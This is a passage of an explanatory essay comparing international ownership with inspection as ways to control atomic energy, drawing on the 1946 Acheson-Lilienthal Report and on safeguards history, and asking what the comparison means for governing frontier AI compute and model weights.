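# International ownership versus inspection as ways to control atomic energy and frontier AI

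## What is the difference between owning dangerous activities internationally and inspecting them?

International ownership and international inspection are two ways to stop countries from misusing a technology that also has peaceful uses. Under inspection alone, governments and companies keep their own plants, and outside inspectors check sites, measurements and records for signs of misuse. Under international ownership, a body answerable to several states holds title to the plants or the materials. The choice dates back to 1946, when Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, advised the United States government to go beyond shared title and seek an international monopoly. One world body would own and operate every plant that could lead to a bomb, and nobody else could lawfully build such a plant. Historians and AI researchers have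 since asked whether the same reasoning applies to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

### From uranium ore to a bomb

Nuclear bombs and nuclear power stations both depend on fission. A neutron, one of the particles that make up atomic nuclei, splits a heavy nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Uranium is the only natural substance that can keep such a reaction going, so every route to a bomb starts with uranium ore. Thorium, a somewhat more abundant metal, cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own, but anyone who already has a fair amount of uranium can use thorium to make more bomb material.

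Mined uranium can be turned into bomb material in two ways. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are forms of one element that differ in weight. Nearly all of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and less than one per cent is uranium-235, which can. The first method, enrichment, separates the two to raise the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need a share of a few per cent, and bomb designers want around 90 per cent. The second method produces a different element, plutonium. Operators put uranium in a reactor (called a "pile" in the 1940s), where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A chemical plant then extracts the plutonium from the used fuel. In 1946 the United States was enriching uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and making plutonium at Hanford in Washington State.

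Both routes to a bomb also have peaceful uses, and the equipment is largely the same. An enrichment plant that supplies power stations can supply a bomb programme if its operators enrich the uranium further. A reactor that makes plutonium also gives off a lot of heat, which can drive a generator. Summerscales (2026) notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that American officials guarded reactor technology closely after the war because anyone who could build a reactor for electricity could build one for plutonium.

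### The 1946 report and its two lists

In January 1946 James F. Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, set up a five-member committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study controls on atomic energy before talks opened at the United Nations. Its members included General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project. The committee gave the detailed work to a board of five consultants. David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, chaired the board. The other members were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives from New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric. After about seven weeks the board delivered its report, now usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Byrnes published it as a basis for discussion rather than as American policy.

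The consultants began by trying to design an inspection system but ended by agreeing unanimously that inspecting national programmes could not provide security by itself. Their alternative depended on dividing atomic work into dangerous and safe activities. Barnard and colleagues counted an activity as dangerous if, as it stood or after subtle alterations, it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality and quantity, and turning that material into a weapon. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though a miner would need a whole chain of further plants to make a bomb.

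| Dangerous: reserved for the international body | Safe: open to nations and private institutions |
| --- | --- |
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry |
| Enriching uranium-235 by any known method | Running small research reactors on denatured fuel, at power levels too low to make much bomb material |
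| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Running power reactors on denatured fuel, with some supervision of design, construction and operation |
| Research and development on atomic explosives | |

"Denatured" fuel is uranium-235 or plutonium with an admixture that spoils it for explosives but leaves it usable in a reactor. Much of the list of safe activities depended on denaturing. The consultants acknowledged that a country could remove the admixture with a plant smaller than Oak Ridge or Hanford, though this would take considerable engineering skill, and that later discoveries might make denatured material usable in bombs. They called the power reactors "more marginal" than the other safe activities. They thought a country that diverted the fuel from one might need two or three years to produce a small number of weapons. They expected the line between safe and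 dangerous activities to move, and wanted the international body to keep redrawing it.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed leaving some atomic work in national hands because an international monopoly over all of it "would be hard to live under", and the resentment could lose the plan its support. The monopoly would still have produced roughly half of the world's atomic power. Safe reactors would burn fuel that only dangerous reactors and enrichment plants could supply, and the consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor implied about one kilowatt from a dangerous one.

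Barnard and colleagues called their proposed owner the Atomic Development Authority. It would be a United Nations agency, created by treaty, with an international staff. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, do all the mining, and own and run the refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-making reactors. Its scientists would do their own research, even on explosives, so that they knew at least as much as anyone trying to evade them. The Authority would lease denatured fuel to nations and private institutions and license the reactors that used it. It would also send out inspectors, chiefly to look for secret mining. It would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that no host could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil.

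Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, took a harsher version of the plan to the United Nations in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Nuclear control today relies mainly on inspection. States and companies own the plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, checks how they use them.

### What frontier AI consists of, and who owns it

Frontier AI runs on AI chips, processors that carry out the huge volumes of arithmetic it requires. Developers connect thousands of these chips into a cluster and house it in a data centre, a large building with the electricity and cooling to run them. The resulting processing power is usually called "compute". Developers use it first for training, in which a program works through vast quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The final numbers, called the model weights,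 are the product the developer has paid for. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference.

Chips are easier to control than model weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that a supplier or government can withhold hardware because it is physical, whereas trained models, data and algorithms are easy to share. A thief can copy a set of weights and run the model on other chips while the owner still has the original, whereas stealing plutonium reduces the owner's stock.

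Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) and Anthropic about 1.2 million, with margins of error of hundreds of thousands either way. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers, including Google's, Meta's and xAI's laboratories, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

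By late 2026, AI laboratories were shifting from renting infrastructure towards owning it. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing still showed $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases, but *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) describes the laboratories as becoming large infrastructure owners themselves. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large AI data centres were in operation or under construction in July 2026, only three of them in China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves, but other developers publish theirs, which lets anyone with enough chips run those models.

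In 1946, the American government owned Oak Ridge and Hanford and could have decided on its own to hand them to an international body. A government that wanted to do the same with frontier AI would first have to acquire the assets, or rights over them, from private companies that often lease from one another.

### Four meanings of ownership

Those leases also show how loose the word "ownership" is. It can mean legal title, day-to-day operation, the right to exclude others, or a vote on decisions. People often hold several of these together, but each can exist without the others.

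A landlord can hold legal title to a property without controlling the work done there. Global Data Center Hub's *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* (2026) describes technology companies that rent an empty building and fill it with their own machines. The landlord owns the building but does not run the chips, cannot stop a competitor from building next door and has no vote on what the tenant trains. Leased nuclear fuel would have worked similarly under the 1946 plan. If a university ran a research reactor, the Authority would keep title to the uranium or plutonium inside it, and other institutions could run reactors of their own. The Authority could attach conditions and send in staff, but those powers would come from the lease and the licence, and would not give it a seat on the university's board. Euratom, the European atomic energy community, today holds comparable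 title to certain nuclear materials that its members' companies use.

The university operates the same reactor without owning the fuel, holding any exclusive right or having a vote in the Authority. Anthropic is in a similar position when it rents chips from SpaceX, whose own AI division competes with it. Epoch AI lists both Anthropic and Google among SpaceX's outside customers, so this arrangement is not exclusive either. "Operation" here can mean keeping the machines running or choosing what they compute. Different companies often do these two jobs, and an international body could take over one without the other.

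An organization can hold the exclusive right to an activity that nobody is carrying out. Barnard and colleagues expected the Authority to leave some uranium deposits unworked, because the world did not need the ore or because auditors would find the site hard to monitor. If the Authority leased such a deposit, somebody else would own it, but only the Authority could lawfully mine it. The Authority would have no vote over the landowner's other affairs. In AI, Microsoft for a time had exclusive access to models that OpenAI built, owned and ran. Malik (2026) reports in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that Microsoft gave up its exclusive access in July 2026. The example is imperfect because Microsoft was also an investor in OpenAI, but the exclusive right began and ended by contract, and the models did not need to change owner.

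Voting power can also be separate from owning and running the facilities. The 1946 consultants wanted a United Nations organ, perhaps the Security Council, to oversee the Authority much as committees of the US Congress oversee federal agencies. That organ would not have owned or run any of the plants, or had any right to do atomic work itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a similar role in a private company. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the company's directors through a special class of stock that carries no economic rights. The trust does not own the chips or train the models. Its power depends on who can override its vote, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

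The Atomic Development Authority was to own or lease everything on the dangerous list, operate it and have an exclusive right over it, while the United Nations held the vote over the Authority. Inspectors have none of these powers. They have a right to enter, measure and report, but someone else must act on what they find. The Authority would still have needed inspectors, because a ban on private uranium mines achieves little unless someone looks for them. Barnard and colleagues suggested that if the Authority suspected a site its staff had no right to enter, it might put its evidence to an international court, which could then ask the government concerned to grant access.

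An international body that owned only one large AI cluster would be in a much weaker position, since companies could keep training models on all the others. Sastry and colleagues list both a joint AI "megaproject" and multiparty control over risky training runs as options for governments. Members could own and operate the megaproject while competitors remained free to train their own models. Multiparty control would give several parties a vote over training runs, even if none of them owned the chips.

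## Why did the 1946 report conclude that inspection alone would fail?

Barnard and colleagues rejected a scheme that combined inspection of national plants with a treaty in which nations renounced atomic bombs. Most early proposals for controlling the bomb started from some version of this idea, which people called "outlawing" the bomb. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada had declared that there could be no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep them to itself. That left a treaty, which someone would have to enforce.

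The consultants studied the scheme with help from a technical committee that the wartime bomb project had set up. The committee included the physicists Luis Alvarez and Philip Morrison. The consultants' case against inspection alone rests on six premises, though they did not number their objections.

### The six premises

Peaceful and military work on atomic energy share most of their steps. Since the same plant can serve either purpose, an inspector at a lawful plant has to work out what the owner intends to do with the product. The consultants concluded that a treaty banning only the bomb would rest on each government's "pledged word". They thought this relied too heavily on good faith, because a country could build atomic bombs in secret and use them without warning.

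*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called national rivalry "the heart of the difficulty". It predicted that governments would compete for uranium and thorium even harder than for oil, because rich deposits occur in fewer places. Each government would also build up its atomic industry, partly as a military reserve, and see its neighbours doing the same without knowing why. Suspicion of those neighbours would give even a government that had signed the treaty honestly a reason to start a secret programme. The report argued that letting nations run plutonium-making reactors while forbidding them to put the plutonium into bombs would itself encourage evasion.

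The third premise is that inspectors would have to watch many places. The technical committee's work persuaded the consultants that every stage from mine to weapon needed some control, on every route to a bomb, and that no single checkpoint was reliable enough on its own. For example, a government could turn to plutonium if inspectors watched only enrichment plants, or supply a hidden reactor from an unrecorded mine if they watched only declared reactors. For security reasons, the consultants could not publish all the technical facts behind this judgement.

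Inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they inspected. In 1946 the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity. The consultants thought such plants would probably always be like that, but noted that no law of nature required it. A government that found a more compact method would have good reason to keep it secret, and inspectors who had never heard of the method would not know what to look for. An agency that did no research of its own would soon fall behind.

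The fifth premise is that policing work puts off the people qualified to do it. Anyone qualified to inspect a plutonium plant could design one instead. The consultants doubted that such people would choose a career of auditing and looking for signs of bad faith, and wrote that the job offered a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

Finally, inspection would cause constant friction. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* the consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant in national hands would need 300 inspectors to have any real hope of preventing diversion. (A diffusion plant enriches uranium by pumping it, as a gas, through porous barriers.) They did not explain who made the estimate or how. The inspectors would check accounts and instruments, question individuals of any rank, and keep track of where scientists, technicians and probably students were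 working. They would also see industrial secrets. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They thought foreign ministries and general staffs might cope with having their country's good faith questioned, but that ordinary citizens would find it harder to have foreigners question it every day. Some officials would obstruct, threaten or bribe inspectors, and others would be accused of doing so.

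Because peaceful and military work overlap, inspectors have to judge intentions. Doing so at every stage takes a large, expert staff, which an agency that only inspects can neither recruit nor keep up to date. The inspectors' presence also aggravates the suspicion it is supposed to settle. For the consultants, the decisive point was that no organization could meet the conditions for successful inspection if inspection was its only instrument. They still described inspection as a vital component of any system of control.

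### Six criteria for a workable plan

Having rejected inspection alone, the consultants set out what an adequate plan would have to do:

- reduce the job of enforcement to a manageable size;
- give clear and reliable warning of a move towards atomic war, early enough for other nations to act, alone or together;
- provide security if it worked, but leave a country such as the United States relatively secure if it collapsed;
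- promote research and beneficial uses, as well as suppressing dangerous ones;
- adapt to new dangers, with room to expand or contract;
- involve international action and minimise rivalry between nations in the dangerous parts of the work.

The last criterion nearly decides the question in advance. Inspection alone leaves dangerous plants under national control, and the consultants believed that national plants made rivalry inevitable. On that view, inspection fails the criterion however good the inspectors are. The fourth criterion also rules out a body that only polices. The consultants thought an international monopoly would give the best early warning, because anyone else who opened a mine or built a reactor would be breaking the law, whatever their purpose.

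None of the six criteria covers whether other governments would sign. The consultants deliberately left that to the negotiators. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, Wu (1972) treats this omission as a central weakness of American policy. Wu distinguishes effectiveness (whether a system would control atomic energy if it were in force) from acceptability (whether the main powers would agree to it). American officials worked hard on effectiveness but hardly discussed acceptability.

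### How much inspection the plan kept

Barnard and colleagues expected the Atomic Development Authority to carry out only one large-scale inspection, the worldwide search for uranium and thorium. Its geologists and mining engineers would need access to national territory. They could use existing knowledge of the ores to limit that access from the start and rule out more areas as they went, but they would keep the right to return to any region if new knowledge gave them a reason. Barnard and colleagues hoped that control of the raw materials would make other elaborate inspection unnecessary, though they said this depended partly on how quickly the Authority took over the mines.

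Fred Searls, a mining engineer who advised Baruch, doubted that anyone could manage all the sources of uranium in this way. Prospectors later found uranium where nobody in 1946 had expected it, and Wu considers these discoveries more important than the arguments at the time. The UN Atomic Energy Commission, which negotiated over the American plan, had already softened this part of the plan in its first report, in December 1946, which did not require the international agency to own mines or ore still in the ground.

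The second kind of inspection covered the reactors that nations and private institutions would run under licence. The Authority would review each design before construction. It could refuse a power reactor that had space for extra uranium or thorium, from which the operator could make new bomb material, and insist that the iron or lead in the structure be impossible to remove. Afterwards, its scientists would visit research reactors as fellow researchers and inspect them at the same time. Its engineers would visit power reactors often, mainly to give technical advice. The consultants expected these visits to reveal more than formal inspection would, because the visitors would know more than their hosts and have something useful to offer.

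This lighter regime relied on denatured fuel. If a government could make bombs from that fuel, a licensed power reactor would be a dangerous plant in national hands with only inspectors to guard it, which is the arrangement the consultants had rejected. Baruch told the United Nations in June 1946 that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing. In April 1947 Oppenheimer, one of the consultants, told a committee of the UN commission that he could not tell how useful it would be and that, as far as he knew, none of his American colleagues could either. He was certain only that it would help somewhat and could not serve as a complete scheme of control (Oppenheimer 1947, *Functions of the International Agency in Research and Development*). Wu reports that nobody had demonstrated it in practice by 1972. The failure of denaturing does not make inspection alone any more workable, but it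 means the consultants' alternative would have needed either more inspection or a wider monopoly than they described.

The Authority could go through an international court to seek access to suspicious sites outside these arrangements. The consultants hoped governments would tolerate such a limited procedure, but conceded that it raised many questions they had not answered.

Two members of Acheson's committee, General Groves and James Conant, complained that the draft played down the need for inspection. Lilienthal agreed to changes, though by Wu's account the tone remained negative. The UN negotiators gave inspection a larger role. The commission's second report, in September 1947, contained 21 proposals on inspections, surveys and explorations, six of them about investigating secret activities. The proposals would have let the agency visit any accessible place, subject in some circumstances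 to warrants or special consent. The commission still expected much less inspection and interference than a system of inspection alone would require. But once the negotiators worked out the details, international ownership no longer looked like a way to avoid intrusive searches altogether.

### Technical premises and political premises

The overlap between peaceful and military work is a matter of physics and engineering, and the need to watch every stage mostly is too. The claim that inspectors would be ignorant rests partly on a technical forecast that methods would change quickly and partly on a claim about how organizations learn. The other three premises concern how people and governments behave. Wu traces the whole argument to the technical overlap but classes most of what follows from it as political, social or organizational. The consultants also wrote that their reasons were "not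 merely technical" but primarily of these three kinds.

The board's conclusion depended most on a forecast of how rival states would behave. The board had expertise in reactors and large industrial plants but no diplomat among its members, so its forecast carried less authority than its technical judgments. The negotiators then treated the conclusion as a technical finding. In April 1948, when the Soviet Union was still refusing the majority's plan, the UN commission passed a resolution in which it complained that the Soviet proposals ignored existing technical knowledge.

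A few months before that resolution, Oppenheimer (1948), in *International Control of Atomic Energy*, distinguished arguments based on the nature of the weapons from arguments based on the postwar political climate. He thought public discussion had perhaps given more weight to the weapons, but that policy should have been based on the political climate.

The consultants also examined the problems with inspection in more detail than those with the Authority. They described at length how a foreign inspector would offend a factory manager, and how officials might bribe or threaten the inspector. For the Authority, they listed the difficult policy questions and expressed confidence that practical answers existed. They mainly compared two extremes, an agency that only policed and a body that owned and ran everything dangerous. They gave little attention to combinations of the two, such as inspectors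 who had their own laboratories and owned the fuel but left the plants in national hands.

### An inspectorate with its own laboratories

The concern that inspectors would be ignorant is the easiest to address without a monopoly. Oppenheimer's *Atomic Explosives* (1946) described the heart of the proposal as an international authority entrusted with research, development and the peaceful use of atomic energy, along with the removal of atomic weapons from national forces. In his testimony the next year, he said he wanted the agency to run large laboratories, similar to those of wartime or of industry, and to take "primary responsibility" for developing reactors, producing nuclear fuel, finding raw materials, improving safety and understanding explosives. He added that this did not mean excluding anyone else from the work.

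Oppenheimer would have had the charter give the agency a research monopoly in only two fields, and possibly a third. The first was atomic explosives. The second was the part of reactor development that used large amounts of explosive or potentially explosive material, since a government that diverted it could pose a military threat. The possible third was the use of radioactive waste products as poisons. Even for explosives, he would have forbidden only work that required significant quantities of nuclear fuel, and not thinking about the subject, because a ban on that would be hard to enforce.

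So an agency could keep its knowledge current by doing research, whether or not others were free to do the same. Its laboratories would also help it recruit able scientists, who could spend part of their time on something other than policing. The premise that policing alone would struggle to attract recruits looks weaker now, because people later made a profession of it. Wu observed in 1972 that the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency were specialists in safeguarding nuclear material, not the researcher-inspectors of the 1946 plan.

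Inspectors could learn from a research arm what kinds of plant are possible, but not what a particular operator has discovered and is keeping secret. Managers who ran the plant would be much better placed to know. Oppenheimer was also discussing research in a system where the agency already controlled the nuclear fuel. He thought a ban on explosives work was enforceable because any competent agency "will know where the nuclear fuel is". An inspectorate that had laboratories but no control over the fuel would have to find out where it was by checking other people's accounts.

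### Rivalry inside the Authority

That leaves rivalry as the main reason for going beyond a well-equipped inspectorate. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said that once an international organization took over the dangerous work, the rivalry would disappear and the problem would become "both hopeful and manageable". This argument has merit, because if no government may lawfully own a uranium mine or an enrichment plant, governments cannot lawfully race to build them, and none can use a civil programme as cover for a military reserve. A government would also have less reason to fear reactors in a neighbouring country if that country did not run them.

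But states would still want much of what they had wanted before, and the Authority would now hand it out. Barnard and colleagues raised many of the resulting disputes themselves. When the world needed only some of its uranium, the Authority would have to choose which countries' mines to work, and compensate countries for the reserves it took over. It would have to put reactors where people needed the heat and electricity, while spreading them so that no country feared another's share. It would decide who received fuel for licensed reactors and at what price. Each of these decisions would make some governments richer or safer than others, so governments would have strong reasons to fight over the Authority's rules, budget and appointments.

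The UN negotiators evidently expected such fights. According to Wu, the commission's second report left the most sensitive decision to the treaty rather than the proposed agency. The treaty would set the principles for distributing plants and stockpiles among countries, because the negotiators thought this was too important to world security for the agency to set the policy. The agency would also need the agreement of the countries concerned on where to put individual facilities and how much to pay for raw materials. It would hold its property in trust for the member states, with strict limits on how it could dispose of it. These restrictions would have protected members from the agency, but they would also have moved the rivalry back to the treaty negotiations, where the same governments would bargain over the same plants.

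International ownership would not have removed the friction over foreigners either, since an internationally staffed plant would bring them in as managers and engineers. One mining executive told Baruch that an international administration would upset wages and that mixing nationalities would make the mines very hard to manage. The consultants could answer that foreign staff would come to produce something, while inspectors would come to look for violations. The difference is real, but the Soviet government objected to both groups.

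Rivalry over a board's decisions is less dangerous than rivalry between secret weapons programmes because it takes place mostly in the open, and winning a vote on where to build a plant does not immediately give a government a bomb. But the government may gain a plutonium plant on its territory that it could later seize. Joint ownership therefore changes what governments compete for and makes some of the competition safer, but the consultants were wrong to describe ownership as removing rivalry.

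The consultants hoped that shared ownership would reduce distrust between the great powers, but those powers would have needed a good deal of trust to set it up. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that close collaboration on atomic energy was unlikely to succeed without comparable cooperation in other fields. In his account, the prevalent American view was that such cooperation would require the Soviet Union to reverse its past policy, and the planners saw atomic energy as an opportunity to bring about that reversal.

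### The assessment of 1972, and an objection about enforcement

Wu concludes that American policymakers relied too heavily on a technical plan of control. The scientists declined to take responsibility for its political feasibility, and when the diplomats could not settle political disagreements, they fell back on what they took to be undeniable technical facts. Wu suggests that the two sides could have begun by identifying the minimum requirements each would accept, then looked for a system that met them. Wu is cautious about whether this would have worked, because it required a profound change in how governments thought about sovereignty and security, and nobody could establish what the Soviet leaders really wanted.

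The failure of the negotiations is weak evidence against the consultants' reasoning. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that several causes were each enough to make the negotiations fail. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust between them had been growing since early 1945, so a milder plan might have failed as well. Because no government ever set up the Authority, nobody has observed whether joint ownership of the whole dangerous sector would have calmed the rivalry or only moved it elsewhere.

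One objection from 1946 applies equally to ownership and inspection. Acheson and Conant described the plan mainly as a "warning device" that would tell other countries in time that someone had started to build weapons. John M. Hancock, a member of Baruch's delegation, doubted that a warning would be enough. After a discussion with Oppenheimer at Baruch's home on 5 April 1946, he wrote that everyone had known what Germany and Japan were doing before the war but that the other countries had not prepared. He doubted that the United States would have gone to war even if it had received the information officially, and he thought Americans would find it very hard to launch an atomic attack because another country had broken the rules. Baruch responded by adding to the plan guaranteed punishments that no great power could veto, which became one of the main points of dispute with the Soviet Union.

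## Is a forbidden plant easier to detect than a misused lawful one?

Under inspection alone, an inspector who finds a uranium mine or a reactor still has to judge the owner's intentions, because governments may lawfully run both. Barnard and colleagues argued that an international monopoly would remove this step. If only the Atomic Development Authority may mine uranium, anyone else who mines it has clearly broken the rules, whatever their reason. They thought inspectors could spot a forbidden operation far more easily than the misuse of a lawful one.

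Detecting a violation involves both finding a plant and interpreting it. A monopoly makes interpretation much easier, but it helps less with finding.

### The mine and the plutonium pile

If every country may mine uranium for peaceful use, inspectors have to follow the ore to the refinery and on to the reactors, and check that none goes missing. Under the monopoly, they only need to find a mine that the Authority does not run. The consultants called the opening of such a mine a "red light" and saw no need to wait for evidence that anyone would misuse the ore.

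A plutonium-making reactor, or "pile", is harder to judge, because a government that says it wants one for electricity may be telling the truth and may still change its mind later. Under the monopoly, a government that took any step towards building such a reactor would be breaking the law, whatever it said the reactor was for. The consultants added that interference with one of the Authority's own plants would be as clear a sign of danger as there could be.

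A forbidden plant would also give earlier warning, because a government that has to start by opening a mine or building a reactor leaves other countries much longer to react than one that already has bomb material. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) examines how much warning inspectors can give once a government has the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates that a government with plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, and everything else ready, needs seven to ten days to shape it into bomb components. The agency's goal is to detect the loss of such material within a month. Cochran, a nuclear physicist, considers both periods far too short for diplomatic pressure to work.

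### Why the books do not balance

At a lawful plant, inspectors rely heavily on accounts. They take the plutonium in stock at the start of a period, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what remains. The result should be zero, but it rarely is, even when nobody has diverted any plutonium, because every measurement has some error and some material, which the IAEA calls "hold-up", stays behind in pipes and filters. Operators mostly estimate hold-up from models, which are less accurate than ordinary measurements, and they may recover some of it only when they dismantle the plant.

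The resulting uncertainty can be large enough to hide a bomb's worth of plutonium. At plants that extract plutonium, Cochran puts the unexplained difference at about 0.5 to 1 per cent of the material passing through. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of used power-reactor fuel a year processes roughly 800 kilograms of plutonium, so the difference comes to 4 to 8 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, and Cochran estimates that a government with one could take a bomb's worth in about a month without detection, unless somebody informed on it.

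Inspectors can avoid false alarms by ignoring small discrepancies, but then they will miss more thefts. The IAEA glossary recommends a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, according to Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of course slides. Because alarms also occur at plants where nothing has been stolen, inspectors can easily leave them unresolved. According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, anomalies at plutonium plants in Japan and Europe remained open for years or even decades because the IAEA was reluctant to treat them as violations.

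### An invented example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much the two kinds of alarm differ. In terms of odds, it is:

odds of cheating after an alarm = odds before it × (chance of the alarm if cheating ÷ chance of the alarm if not)

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1 per cent of governments are secretly working on a bomb, so the odds that any given government is cheating are 1 to 99. Under inspection alone, inspectors find an anomaly at a lawful plant in 50 per cent of cheating countries and 5 per cent of honest ones. An anomaly is ten times as likely if the government is cheating, so finding one raises the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 per cent.

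Under a monopoly, inspectors find an unlicensed plant in 30 per cent of cheating countries and 0.1 per cent of honest ones, so a discovery is 300 times more likely if the government is cheating. If 1 per cent of governments cheat, a discovery raises the probability that a government is cheating from 1 per cent to about 75 per cent (odds of 300 to 99). The table applies the same figures to 10,000 imaginary governments, 100 of which are cheating.

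| Invented figures | Anomaly at a lawful plant | Discovery of an unlicensed plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating governments that set off the alarm | 50 | 30 |
| Honest governments that set off the alarm | 495 | about 10 |
| Probability of cheating after an alarm | 9% | 75% |
| Cheating governments that set off no alarm | 50 | 70 |
| Probability of cheating after no alarm | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Searching for unlicensed plants raises far fewer alarms and catches fewer cheats than checking licensed plants for anomalies, but its alarms are much more useful to a government deciding whether to act. Anyone who acted on every anomaly would accuse about ten honest governments for each guilty one. However, finding no unlicensed plants is slightly less reassuring than finding no anomalies.

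Inspectors could collect more evidence before accusing anyone. A second, independent anomaly would raise the probability of misuse to about 50 per cent. But two anomalies at the same plant are often not independent, since residue in the pipes can cause both. Inspectors would do better to have the operator clean out the equipment and measure again, which takes time and cooperation.

The 75 per cent depends heavily on how rarely honest governments break the rule. A company mining vanadium, which can occur with uranium, might dig up uranium without its government's knowledge. A government might also build an unlicensed reactor for electricity if the Authority had put its plants elsewhere. If 1 per cent of honest governments had an unlicensed plant for reasons like these, finding one would raise the probability of a bomb programme to only 23 per cent. A national violation would clearly be a breach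 of the law, but it would not necessarily be the "unambiguous danger signal of warlike purposes" that the consultants described. Whether it revealed a warlike purpose would depend partly on how fairly the Authority distributed fuel and power.

### Finding the hidden plant

The consultants admitted that a government could use camouflage or a remote location to hide a single operation. But they thought it should be impossible to hide the whole effort, because a government that wanted enough bombs to pose a threat would need many separate plants, several of them hard to disguise.

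This argument is strong if the government needs the whole chain. Suppose a programme requires five unlicensed plants and inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, inspectors have an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one plant. If the government needs only one hidden plant, because it can get its material elsewhere, the chance of detection is 30 per cent.

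Lawful national plants are one source of that material. Cochran quotes Marvin Miller, a safeguards specialist, on how this could work with centrifuges, the spinning machines that now do most enrichment. The operator of a declared plant could understate its capacity, wait for the inspectors to finish their monthly visit, and then enrich extra uranium to the low level that power stations use. A hidden plant fed with this uranium could be much smaller than one fed with natural uranium. A monopoly would close national enrichment plants, cutting off this supply and forcing a cheating government to build more of the chain itself. In this respect, a monopoly makes a secret programme easier to find as well as easier to interpret.

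The Authority's own plants would still be unable to account for all their plutonium, because some would collect in pipes and filters and measurements would have errors. International staff would have less reason than a national operator to steal plutonium, but an employee who passed some to the host government could hide the loss within the same 0.5 to 1 per cent margin.

Technology has also made hidden plants smaller than the consultants expected. Miller calculated that a centrifuge plant could produce 25 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium a year, about enough for one bomb, using less than 100 kilowatts of power and about 500 square metres of floor space, roughly the area of two tennis courts. The centrifuges run under vacuum, so leaks mostly draw air in and little uranium escapes for inspectors to detect. Extracting plutonium in secret could also be quick. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge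 estimate that a simple plant could start work four to six months after construction began and produce its first 10 kilograms of plutonium about a week later.

A legal ban cannot compensate for a poor search. If the chance of finding an unlicensed plant in the invented example fell from 30 to 3 per cent, inspectors would miss 97 of every 100 cheating governments. Each discovery would also be weaker evidence of cheating, because honest mistakes would make up a larger share of the finds.

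### Lines that inspectors can see

A bright-line rule also requires that outsiders be able to observe the forbidden act. They can usually observe uranium mining, but research on atomic explosives, which the consultants also reserved for the Authority, can take place in an ordinary laboratory. The consultants also required that licensed power reactors contain no extra uranium or thorium. Inspectors could check this without judging the operator's motive, but they would have to look inside a lawful reactor.

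Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, contrasts a ban on nuclear tests with the rules on biological weapons. A test ban draws a fairly clear line because a country has either tested a bomb or it has not. The biological rules permit defensive work but forbid offensive work, and Roberts calls the boundary between the two "murky".

Treaty designers can sometimes distinguish clearly between permitted and forbidden activity inside a lawful plant. If an enrichment plant may make only low-enriched uranium, any highly enriched uranium there is evidence of a breach. Since 1995 inspectors have looked for it by collecting particles from surfaces near the centrifuges. Miller considered this method a significant deterrent because some particles nearly always escape and laboratories can analyse them very precisely. The method cannot show that an operator has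 exceeded a limit on the amount of low-enriched uranium, because particles from the excess look the same as particles from the permitted amount.

Plant design can also help. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950), the law professor David Cavers suggested requiring reactor designs that let operators remove plutonium only slowly. Inspectors who visited often and at irregular intervals would then almost certainly catch an illicit removal in progress. The proposal was part of an interim plan that would not need inspectors at every reactor all the time.

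### A ban gives the same signal

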